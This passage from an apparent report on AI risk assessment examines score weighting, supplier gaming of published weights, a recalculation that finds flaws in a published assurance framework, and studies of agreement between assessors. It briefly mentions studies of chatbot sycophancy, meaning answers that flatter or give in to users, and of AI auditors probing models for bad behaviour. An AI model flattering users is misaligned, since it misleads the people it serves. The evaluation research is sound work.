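The structure of a tree of claims and tests can also create weights that nobody chose. Suppose a framework tests a claim about explanations in two ways and a claim about security in eight. If it averages the results within each claim and then across the two claims, each explanation test counts for 25 per cent of the total and each security test for about 6 per cent. Explicit weights on the tests would make the choice visible, though somebody would still have to justify them. If a test for wrongful suspensions had a weight of 3 and two record-keeping tests had a weight of 1 each, a tool that failed only the suspension test would score 40 per cent, and one that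 failed only a record-keeping test would score 80 per cent.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by estimating quantities. It adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight, in which engineers trace how a fault could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. AI systems have little history to draw on, so assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each about ten times the one below. They also record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

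For example, an assessor might put the chance that the welfare tool exposes its whole database at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the cost at between £1 million and £10 million. The average annual loss is then between £100 and £10,000. The wide range reflects how little the assessor knows. The calculation needs no weight for likelihood against severity, because probability multiplied by cost is the average loss. But a framework that puts deaths, lost income and privacy breaches on one severity scale still needs weights to set how much of one harm equals another.

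The written assumptions are more useful to an outsider than the totals. If the assessor had assumed that only ten employees could reach the database, a reader who knew that the figure was 300 could move the likelihood up a band and see the estimated loss rise tenfold. But the reader could not correct an assumption the assessor never wrote down, or count risks the assessor never thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce such omissions by having assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to other systems.

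### Whether published weights invite gaming

A supplier that knows the weights can look for the cheapest way to raise its score. Suppose record-keeping and explanations each have a weight of one-sixth. For £10,000, a supplier could fill in standard templates and raise its record-keeping score from 0.4 to 0.9, which adds 0.083 to the total. Redesigning the explanations might cost £50,000 and raise their score from 0.2 to 0.4, which adds only 0.033. The supplier will choose the templates, even if they don't help claimants.

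Publishing the weights can make them less accurate. Good records might have predicted safe systems because careful suppliers kept them. Once every supplier knows that good records earn points, careless suppliers will keep them too, and records will no longer predict which systems are safe.

Keeping the weights secret is a poor remedy, because suppliers can often work them out. In the earlier example, the scores and totals of Tools A and B are enough to calculate all three weights, because the weights must add up to 1. A large company with many assessed products could do this easily, but a small competitor or a claimants' group could not. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from noticing that a framework underweights the harms that affect them.

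A better remedy is to score things that a supplier can't improve without improving the system. For example, the assessor could pick 20 past decisions at random and check whether an investigator can reconstruct each one from the records, instead of counting documents. A supplier that optimised for this test would end up with useful records. The OECD notes that combining scores with a geometric mean gives a stronger incentive to improve the lowest scores than an arithmetic mean does, and floors do so even more directly.

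The department can also publish its rules without publishing its test cases. Suppliers would know in advance that error rates count for 45 per cent and how the assessor will measure them, but not which claims the test will include. The department could release the claims afterwards, with personal details removed, and use new ones next time.

Weights will still need to change as suppliers adapt or priorities shift. The OECD considers fixed weights suitable for tracking progress over time and changing weights suitable for setting priorities. When the department revises its weights, it could publish each tool's score under both the old and new weights for a year. If Tool A's score fell from 0.705 to 0.685, buyers could then see that the new weights caused the drop.

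## A published AI assurance score recalculated

*Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, published in March 2026 by Aoun Muhammad and Kin-Choong Yow of the University of Regina, gives its formulas, thresholds and results, so readers can check the calculations. The framework requires more evidence as risk rises, uses the weaker of two evidence scores to set the limit, and includes a supplementary file of inputs and weights. Muhammad and Yow applied it to five simulated cases. Based on the published numbers, a framework can adopt all three design principles and still treat some riskier systems better than safer ones.

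### How the risk score works

The framework begins with a governance risk score between 0 and 1. An assessor rates the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of harm from 0 to 1 and converts their product into a severity score:

severity = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k sets how sharply the curve bends. The risk score is a weighted average of severity and five other ratings, with weights that each organisation chooses. The table applies it to the welfare tool, using invented ratings and weights, a likelihood and impact of 0.8, and a k of 3.

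| Component | What it covers | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Likelihood and impact of harm | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Context | Sector, people affected and their rights | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Governance | Controls required before deployment | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Technical exposure | Openness to attack, links to other systems | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environmental exposure | Uncertain conditions, hostile users | 0.6 | 0.1 |
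| Residual risk | Risk left after safeguards | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Risk score** | | **0.78** | **1.0** |

The curve brings the scores of high risks closer together, although Muhammad and Yow chose it to keep those risks distinguishable. With k at 3, raising L × I from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.19 to the severity score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.02.

The average can also hide an extreme severity rating. With the same weights, a system certain to cause the worst possible harm would get 0.95 for severity. If its other five ratings were 0.2, its risk score would be only 0.58, which is in the middle tier of the framework's five.

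### Two evidence indices and a gate

The framework then scores the evidence. A traceability index measures whether somebody could reconstruct how the system was built and what it did, and an explainability index measures the quality of its explanations. Each is a weighted average of items scored from 0 to 1, with these default weights:

| Traceability item | Weight | Explainability item | Weight |
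|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and versions of the data | 0.20 | Faithfulness to the model's behaviour | 0.20 |
| Versions of the model and its settings | 0.20 | Stored records of explanations | 0.20 |
| Logs and audit trails | 0.20 | Stability under small changes | 0.15 |
| Checkpoints for changes and approvals | 0.20 | Coverage of outputs and groups | 0.15 |
| Same results when rerun | 0.20 | Usefulness to the people who read them | 0.15 |
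| | | Consistency across training runs | 0.15 |

The risk score determines the minimum for each index. The last step, which Muhammad and Yow call a gate, is a decision based on how the indices compare with their minimums. A sandbox is a closed environment for testing.

| Tier | Risk score | Traceability floor | Explainability floor | Meets both floors | Misses a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
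| High | 0.70–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| Moderate | 0.50–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox |
| Low | 0.30–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |
| Minimal | Below 0.30 | None | None | Research sandbox only | – |

The welfare tool's risk score of 0.78 puts it in the High tier. Because its explainability index is 0.2, the framework would block the tool even if its records were perfect.

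The framework also produces a total, the Assurance Adequacy Score, which is the geometric mean of the risk score and the lower of the two indices. For the first case below, that is √(0.62 × 0.714), or 0.665.

| Case | Risk score | Traceability | Explainability | Recalculated total | Published total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: intrusion detector in a laboratory | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.665 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
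| A2: the same detector in a security centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls |
| B1: biometric access control, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.478 | 0.48 | Block |
| B2: biometric access control, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.812 | 0.814 | Deploy with continuous audits |
| C1: credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.779 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls |

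The small differences for B2 and C1 are consistent with rounding in the published inputs. Muhammad and Yow themselves helped build the intrusion detector. According to *L-XAIDS* (2025), it labels network traffic as normal or malicious and uses a technique called LIME to explain individual predictions to security staff.

Reproducing the totals is only a first step. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. They reproduced the original examples where they could, then altered them to look for implausible results, keeping the original weights so that nobody could attribute those results to different settings. They found implausible results for nine methods, and the other three had no worked example suitable for the test. They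 argue that a single counterexample can cast doubt on a method, even though a single plausible example cannot show that it is trustworthy. The University of Regina framework can be tested the same way.

### More risk earns a higher total

Cases A1 and A2 have identical evidence, but A2 is riskier and gets the higher total, 0.770 against 0.665. Muhammad and Yow's formula raises the total as the risk score rises, although they say that a higher risk score reduces the total when the evidence stays the same. Doubling the risk score multiplies the total by √2, an increase of 41 per cent. The total therefore violates monotonicity, the requirement that more risk should never produce a better result.

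The cause may be confusion about what the risk score measures. The paper's abstract calls it a "Governance Readiness Score", while the rest of the paper calls it a governance risk score. The formula would make sense if the score measured readiness, because a high value would then be good. But the floors rise with the score, which makes sense only if it measures risk.

In the framework's defence, the total does not affect the decision, which depends only on the risk tier and the two floors. The published algorithm just reports the total beside the decision. (The results table describes B2's total as "above the threshold", but the framework defines no threshold for totals.) This defence is weaker because the paper also presents the total as a continuous ranking of readiness. A buyer who used that ranking would put B2 first, although it has the joint-highest risk score and only just meets its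 explainability floor.

### Safer systems get less freedom

The decisions have a similar fault, because a higher risk score can lead to wider deployment. Suppose the intrusion detector's evidence stays at 0.714 and 0.735 while its risk score rises from zero. Below 0.30, the framework keeps the detector in a research sandbox. It allows internal use from 0.30, a pilot from 0.50 and general deployment with controls from 0.70. It blocks the detector only when the risk score reaches 0.85.

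A1's evidence already meets the floors for the High tier, so only its lower risk keeps it in a pilot. Better evidence would not change the decision, because a Moderate-tier system with perfect scores gets the same one. In discussing the detector, Muhammad and Yow nevertheless attribute a conditional outcome to incomplete traceability evidence.

The welfare tool's supplier could lose permission to deploy the tool by making it safer. Suppose the supplier improves the explanations, raising the traceability index to 0.75 and the explainability index to 0.72. With a risk score of 0.78 and a total of 0.75, the tool qualifies for deployment with controls. The supplier then adds a safeguard that cuts the likelihood rating from 0.8 to 0.6 and the residual risk rating from 0.7 to 0.3. The risk score falls to 0.69, the total falls to 0.71, and the tool qualifies only for a pilot. A supplier who understood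 this would have a reason to leave the safeguard out or exaggerate the tool's risk.

The strangest rule applies to the lowest tier, where a spam filter with a risk score of 0.2 could never leave the research sandbox, however strong its evidence. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no rules for minimal-risk systems, which the European Commission says make up the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU. Muhammad and Yow justify the restriction by describing lowest-tier systems as having "almost negligible controls". That description might fit an unfinished research prototype, but their algorithm uses only the risk score and never checks what controls a system has.

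### A zero inside a passing index

The weakest-score rule applies between the two indices, but within each index high scores can make up for low ones. If nobody could reproduce a system's results but it had full marks on the other four traceability items, its traceability index would be 4 × 0.20, or 0.80, which meets the minimum score for the Critical tier.

Explainability has less protection. A system whose explanations bore no relation to how it reached its decisions would score zero for faithfulness, but with full marks elsewhere it would still get 0.80, above the Critical floor of 0.75. In the High tier, a system could score zero for both stability and usefulness and still reach the floor of 0.70. Muhammad and Yow are right that a system can't pass just by having explanations, since full marks for coverage and stored records alone would give only 0.35. But a system with stable, readable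 explanations could still pass if those explanations were wrong.

A zero on one item caps the index at 1 minus that item's weight. The floor therefore rules out a zero only if the item's weight is more than 1 minus the floor. At the Critical tier, a traceability item would need a weight above 0.20 and an explainability item a weight above 0.25, and none of the default weights is high enough.

Splitting one of the other items in two and weighting all six equally would further reduce the zero's effect on the score, as adding dimensions does in any average. Graydon and Holloway found a similar effect in one of the methods they tested. In an example with 21 hazards, ruining the evidence about one of them lowered the calculated support for the safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they merged 19 of the well-documented hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the result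 fell to 0.08.

Readers cannot always tell from an index alone whether any item scored zero. A2's traceability index of 0.714 could come from five similar scores, or from one zero and four scores averaging 0.89. B2's index of 0.86 is possible only if every item scored at least 0.30. The supplementary file gives the item scores for each case, which a buyer should check before relying on the index.

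*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses the same problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can recognise almost every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar's framework therefore sets separate limits on errors in critical details such as amounts and signs, and a high overall score cannot make up for exceeding them.

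### Decisions that depend on hundredths of a point

B2 has an explainability index of 0.75, exactly the floor for its tier. If the risk score is exactly 0.88, the published total of 0.814 implies a more precise index of about 0.753 (0.814² ÷ 0.88). A drop of 0.03 on any one explainability item would push the index below the floor and change the decision from deployment to a block, since the Critical tier has no outcome between the two.

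If the index had a standard error of 0.02 (an invented figure), there would be roughly a 44 per cent chance that B2's true score was below the floor. A table that gives only "deploy" doesn't show this uncertainty.

A2's traceability index is only 0.014 above the floor for the High tier, and its risk score is only 0.02 below the Critical tier. If its risk score rose to 0.85, A2 would miss both of the Critical tier's floors and the framework would block it.

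### What local adjustment could fix

Muhammad and Yow describe their cases as demonstrations, not real deployments, and say that organisations may need to adjust the thresholds to their own tolerance for risk. They also recommend varying the weights within plausible ranges to see whether the tier or the decision changes. These precautions are sensible, but the faults in the total and the decisions would be just as serious with real data, because they come from the rules themselves.

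Varying the weights would quickly expose the problem with B2's position. It would be less likely to expose the reversed treatment of risk, because A2 would beat A1 under every set of weights that kept A2's risk score higher and the evidence equal. The ranking could therefore appear stable in a sensitivity analysis even though it was consistently the wrong way round.

Muhammad and Yow also simulated uncertainty in the risk scores. They recalculated each score many times with varying inputs, then compared the median with the 90th percentile, a more pessimistic estimate. Under these rules, using the pessimistic figure can lead to a less restrictive decision. If A1's 90th percentile were 0.71, an assessor who used it would move A1 from a pilot to deployment with controls.

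Organisations can make a low score on a particular item matter more by raising that item's weight. If reproducibility had a weight of 0.25, for example, a system that scored zero on it could reach a traceability index of at most 0.75, too low for the Critical tier. But the weights must add up to 1, so at most four of the five traceability items can have more than 0.20, and at most three of the six explainability items can have more than 0.25. Moving the boundaries between tiers would not fix the decisions either, because a safer system could still end up in a tier with fewer freedoms.

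### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to replace the total with a safety margin. This is found by subtracting each index's floor from the index and taking the smaller result. A2's results are 0.014 for traceability and 0.035 for explainability, so its margin is 0.014. A negative margin means the system has failed. The margin never rises with risk, because the floors never fall as risk rises. Another option is to put 1 minus the risk score into the original formula, so that the total falls as risk rises. A1 would then score 0.52 and A2 0.35. But no system in the Critical tier could score above 0.39, and the total still would not show whether a system had passed.

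The decisions need conditions that only become stricter as risk rises. Any system that met its floors could go into general use. Minimal-risk systems would need only a basic check that they belong in that tier, Low and Moderate systems would need basic controls, and High and Critical systems would keep their present conditions. The penalties for missing a floor could stay as they are.

A minimum score for each item would prevent high scores on other items from offsetting a zero. If every item had to score at least 0.5, the system with irreproducible results would fail despite its traceability index of 0.80. The framework could guarantee the same item minimum through the index alone, but it would have to raise the minimum index to 0.90, which would also reject many systems with no serious weakness.

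Borderline scores need a buffer. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the body that accredits British laboratories, includes rules under which an item passes only if the probability of wrongly accepting it is below a set maximum. Lonkar similarly compares a pessimistic estimate of the error rate with its limit. With a standard error of 0.02 and a 5 per cent limit on wrongful acceptance, each index would have to exceed its floor by 0.033. If an index was less than 0.033 above its floor, or no more than 0.033 below it, the assessor would ask for more evidence.

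The table applies these changes to the five cases, assuming that every item meets its own floor.

| Case | Published total | Published decision | Margin | Repaired decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout | 0.114 | General use with basic controls |
| C1 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls | 0.05 | Deploy with controls |
| A2 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls | 0.014 | More evidence needed |
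| B2 | 0.814 | Deploy with continuous audits | 0.00 | More evidence needed |
| B1 | 0.48 | Block | −0.54 | Block |

B2 has the highest published total but only the fourth-largest margin, while A1 moves from fourth place to first. Even if the standard error fell to 0.01, A2 and B2 would still miss the required margin, which would then be 0.016. More precise measurement alone would therefore not be enough, and their suppliers would have to improve the records or the explanations themselves.

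After these repairs, the risk score is still an average, so a severe harm could still end up in a middle tier. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework with no combined score. It treats a system as high-consequence if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, whatever safeguards exist, and credits a safeguard only after tests show that it works under realistic failures. The system that was certain to cause the worst possible harm could not then end up in a middle tier. However, a department with fifty systems would have no number to rank them by. Srivastava acknowledges that the framework is untested, and its worked example is synthetic.

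A department that wants a ranking could combine the two approaches. It could choose the tier by the worst plausible harm, apply the floors, and use the margin only to decide which systems to re-examine first.

### What publication made possible

Because Muhammad and Yow published their rules and results, an outsider can confirm the formula from the totals, recover a third decimal place for B2, test systems the paper didn't cover, and find places where the text and results disagree. For example, they say in their discussion that the credit-scoring system received a conditional outcome because of its explanations, but their table lists the outcome as "deploy with controls". The published rules support the table, since both indices are above 0.70.

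The journal accepted the paper in March 2026, two months after submission, even though the paper's table contradicts its claim that higher risk lowers the total. Disclosure helps only if somebody does the calculations, and the owner of a framework could do some of them before publishing. The owner could raise the risk score while holding the evidence constant, then set each item to zero in turn. Those two checks would have exposed the reversed decisions and the hidden zeros without any data from real systems.

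Recalculation also cannot show that the inputs are right. A1 and A2 have the same evidence scores, to three decimal places, although one is a laboratory prototype and the other is meant for a working security centre with its own logs, staff and attackers. The paper defines each item but does not explain what would justify scoring audit trails, for example, at 0.7 rather than 0.6. If a second assessor scored one of A2's traceability items 0.1 lower, its index would fall from 0.714 to 0.694 and the outcome would change from "deploy with controls" to "block".

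## Whether independent assessors reach the same result

An outsider can check the arithmetic behind the University of Regina totals, but the welfare department also needs to know whether another assessor would have given its fraud tool the same scores. The tool got 0.2 for explanations because caseworkers correctly explained 12 of 60 flags. A second assessor could check that score in three ways.

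| Check | What the second assessor does | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Divides 12 by 60 and works out the average again | Arithmetic mistakes |
| Rescoring | Reads the notes from the same 60 interviews and decides which explanations were correct | The assessor's judgement |
| Fresh assessment | Interviews caseworkers about 60 other flags | Judgement, the choice of flags and any change in the tool |

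Recalculation nearly always succeeds when a framework publishes its inputs and formula, so its success is weak evidence that the other two checks would succeed. A more lenient assessor might accept 21 of the 60 explanations, which would raise the score to 0.35. Two assessors with identical judgement can also get different results if they sample different flags. If caseworkers can explain 20 per cent of all flags, two random samples of 60 will give scores at least 0.1 apart about one time in five.

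### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two assessors give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two assessors each decide whether each of the same 100 AI tools should pass. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| | Most tools pass | Half the tools pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors pass the tool | 88 | 45 |
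| Both fail it | 2 | 45 |
| Only the first assessor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second assessor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. As *CUAAudit* (2026) explains, it ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the assessors agree no more often than chance would predict. The formula is:

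kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When most tools pass, each assessor passes 93 of the 100. If they chose at random at that rate, both would pass a tool 86.5 per cent of the time (0.93 × 0.93) and both would fail it 0.5 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.07). Chance agreement is therefore 87 per cent, and kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.13, or 0.23. The low figure reflects a real problem, because each assessor fails seven tools but they both fail only two of the same ones. A supplier with a bad tool would therefore have a good chance of passing by switching assessors.

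Kappa can also seem too low when assessors agree on most items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether comments in human-written reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7 per cent of 568 comments, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81. Readers need the underlying counts to interpret such a gap.

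On a scale with several levels, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on the weighting, and one more match would have raised the highest figure to 0.87. The paper reports all three figures but uses the weighting that gave 0.74, which was chosen before anyone compared the ratings.

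### What 196 CVSS users disagreed about

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, uses a formula that always turns the same answers into the same score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested whether different people give the same answers. In the winter of 2020–21, they surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each participant used version 3.1 to rate four of eight real flaws from short written descriptions.

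The researchers focused on three questions whose answers depend relatively little on how a company configures its software: where an attack can come from, whether it requires a user to do something, and whether it affects systems beyond the flawed one, which CVSS calls scope.

| Question | Flaw | Official answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can an attacker strike from? | Chrome mishandles an image inside a PDF | Internet | About 70% |
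| | Adobe's PDF reader mishandles a PDF | The machine itself | About 60% |
| | A banking app doesn't check which server it is talking to | Internet | About 60% |
| Must a user do something? | The victim clicks on a malicious link | Yes | 76% |
| | The victim visits a page that contains malicious code | Yes | 58% |

Participants had the most trouble with scope, which is whether an attack spreads beyond the flawed system. For each of five flaws, about 60 per cent said that the attack stayed within the system and 40 per cent said that it spread. The split was the same whichever answer was officially correct, so the answers barely distinguished between the flaws.

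These disagreements affect scores. The US government's database gives a score of 5.4 to the flaw involving malicious code on a page. Changing only the answers about scope and user action can lower that score to 4.6 or raise it to 6.4. All three scores count as medium, but a company that first fixes everything above 6 would prioritize the flaw only if it scored 6.4.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated four flaws, two of which they had rated before. For 68 per cent of them, the severity level of at least one repeated flaw changed.

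| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code on a page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe's PDF reader | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 severity ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. Almost as many went down as up, so the participants had not simply become stricter. Two assessors can therefore disagree without holding different views, since even one assessor may give two different answers.

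Wunder and colleagues found that experience with CVSS and attendance at official training courses made no significant difference to how often participants chose the official answers. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who knew how the documents treat difficult cases. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation.

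The researchers mainly blame the questions and the guidance. About 30 per cent of participants had never read the official documents, which spread advice on hard cases across three texts. Most used an online calculator with brief explanations, which may have convinced them they knew enough, although the study didn't test this. Some participants also worked backwards from the score they thought was right. One chose "physical contact" as the route of attack for a minor weakness because the honest answer would have produced a score that seemed too high.

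They therefore want FIRST, which owns CVSS, to put fuller guidance in the calculator, gather the hard cases in one place, define the three questions more precisely and rethink scope. They also want clear instructions for weaknesses that can't cause damage on their own, such as a server revealing its software version. FIRST has since dropped the scope question in version 4.

The study probably overstates how inconsistent CVSS scores are overall, because the researchers chose flaws that experts argue about. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas at work an average of ten people take part in an evaluation. But the disputed flaws included common and dangerous types, and AI assessors usually face vaguer questions than whether a user has to click on something.

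### The few studies of AI assessments

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 test whether two assessors give the same AI system the same risk score. Most cover one part of an assessment and involve a handful of raters.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) report the closest test in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Their framework scores a project's security controls from 0 to 3 and uses fixed rules to work out which attacks are feasible. They proved that stronger controls never make the result worse. Two assessors scored 15 controls in frozen copies of each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (kappa = 0.41).

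Most of the gaps between the assessors' scores were a single level, but one assessor gave KServe's checks for security flaws a 0 and the other gave them a 2. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a safeguard but its files didn't show that anyone enforced it. Huang and colleagues settled such cases by choosing the lower score. They expect one-level gaps to have little effect on the final results. That may be true of their framework, but if a framework sets minimum scores, one level can decide whether a system passes.

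Comparing only total scores can hide disagreements about individual controls. The two assessors differed on four of vLLM's 15 controls, yet both sets of scores add up to 12.

Experts agreed even less in two medical studies. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents that do medical research. They gave only 28 the same rank, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. *MedSkillAudit* treats this level of agreement as a realistic upper limit for an automated auditor. But an automated auditor could reach that limit and still be a poor guide, because the experts' own ratings were so unreliable.

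In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the responses. The experts agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which matter directly for safety. They disagreed consistently because they followed different clinical approaches. Averaging their ratings would produce a stable number that hid this disagreement, so a framework's designers should choose which approach to follow or publish the ratings separately.

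Assessors seem to agree more when the questions are simpler. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), raters judged whether a chatbot's answers were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or gave in to the user. The average kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict but only 0.21 for a score from 1 to 5. A framework that scores explanations to two decimal places may therefore imply more precision than its assessors can achieve.

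Sorting AI systems into risk tiers mostly involves answering yes-or-no questions, but there is little evidence on consistency here either. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or logged 78 employees of a large company as they used an online tool to classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Legal definitions confused many of them, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. However, the study examined what support people needed and did not measure how often two people put the same system in the same tier.

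### Replacing judgement with observable facts

Murphy and Matthews argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) that companies rely too heavily on subjective ratings. A team typically rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5, with only broad guidance on what the numbers mean. People tend to be optimistic about their own projects and to stick to the first estimate they hear. They also have a reason to choose low numbers, since a high rating can delay a launch or require more spending.

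Their solution is a list of 64 factors that an assessor can document, grouped into seven categories such as data, security and outside suppliers. Some factors concern likelihood, such as whether the company has tested for bias, and others concern impact, such as how many people a mistake would affect. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. A system with many users and data that is both sensitive and valuable would get at least a 4 for the impact of a data leak.

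Counting factors should make ratings easier to check, because a reader can ask which ones the assessor counted. But someone still has to decide how many users is "many", and the rule lets assessors adjust the result to suit the context. Four factors are also enough to reach the maximum rating of 5, so a system with eight gets the same rating as one with four.

Murphy and Matthews then suggest a formula that leaves much of the result to judgement:

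risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Suppose two assessors both rate the welfare tool 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. One rates the caseworker review 3 for effectiveness, which gives a risk score of 6.4. The other rates it 4, which gives 3.2. A one-level disagreement about a single safeguard halves the score, and a rating of 5 would reduce it to zero.

Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework improves assessments or reduces incidents. Huang and colleagues' assessors looked at the same files and still disagreed on 40 per cent of the scores, which suggests that observable evidence helps less than one might hope. A worked example for each level of each factor would be a useful addition, especially for safeguards that are documented but may not operate in practice.

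### What a second assessor needs

A second assessor can repeat an assessment only if they can access the same system, see the raw results and find out which version of the method produced the score. Repeat runs also have to give similar results, or nobody can tell a real disagreement between assessors from random variation.

RiskRubric, a rating scheme from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), has rules on most of these points. It gives AI systems a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. The original scheme relied on a single testing program, or "scanner". Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced that several organisations would run their own scanners under a shared method, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each scanner must:

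- keep its raw test results for audit
- declare which version of the method it uses
- disclose when it is scoring a product made by its own organisation or an affiliate
- produce stable scores when it tests the same system again

The version matters because the new method changes the weights and replaces one of the six dimensions. The table shows the effect with invented scores, before any adjustment for the type of system.

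| Dimension | Score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | 60 | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 90 | 5% | – |
| Excessive agency (whether the system stays within its limits) | 40 | – | 16% |
| **Total** | | **81.0** | **72.4** |

A buyer who didn't know the versions might think the system had become worse, or that one of two scanners had made a mistake.

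The stability rule is less useful because Catteddu says only that repeat scores must be stable within "reasonable bounds". If scores for an unchanged system had a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty, which could change a grade. CSA could publish the variation for each scanner so that buyers could tell whether a 5-point gap was meaningful.

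Keeping the raw results helps only if a second assessor can see them. Catteddu doesn't specify who may audit them, and the listed rules don't give anyone else access to the system. An outsider can often test a public model without permission, but not an agent that runs inside a company.

RiskRubric will attach a confidence index to each score, based on how many scanners contributed to it. Several scanners are better than one, but they may make the same mistakes. If all of them used the same AI model to judge answers, their agreement would add little evidence. The index would be more informative if it also accounted for how different the scanners' methods were.

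Automated testing makes rescoring easy, but a new assessment can still produce a different result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied AI auditors, which are models that probe another model for bad behaviour. Three AI judges scored the same transcripts and agreed moderately well, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the background information an auditor received could affect the behaviour it drew out. A second assessor could check the judges' scores if the transcripts were kept, but would also need the auditor's full instructions to repeat the audit.

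A second assessor also needs to know what the original test was for. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the risk they are testing and the kind of user they have in mind. If one assessor tests a model with ordinary requests and another uses a skilled attacker's techniques, they could reach opposite conclusions that are both correct.

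The US standards agency NIST avoids such differences by running the same test on every model. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data with the same metrics and publishes the results. This makes models easier to compare, but it can't show whether another well-designed test would rank them in the same order.

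### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Two assessors can also agree because both have a reason to please the same client. No agreement statistic would reveal this, since a shared bias raises agreement.

The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. Suppose an assessment firm earns £600,000 of its £1 million annual income from one AI company. If the firm writes a harsh report, it could lose that £600,000, because the company could easily switch to a more lenient assessor. A firm with fifty clients who all pay the same amount would lose only 2 per cent of its income if one left.

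Collecting the money centrally could weaken this pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Assessors would then depend less on any one company. But the Forum is the companies' industry body, so the fund would need independent managers to choose the assessors. Otherwise the industry could still favour lenient ones.

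Other rules deal with personal and business ties. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that people step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being evaluated. It also argues that assessors should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, because they would then be judging their own work. This restriction is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

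The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for independence, and its AEF-1 standard covers outside evaluations of developers' systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and have full control over what they publish. Their pay must not depend on the result.

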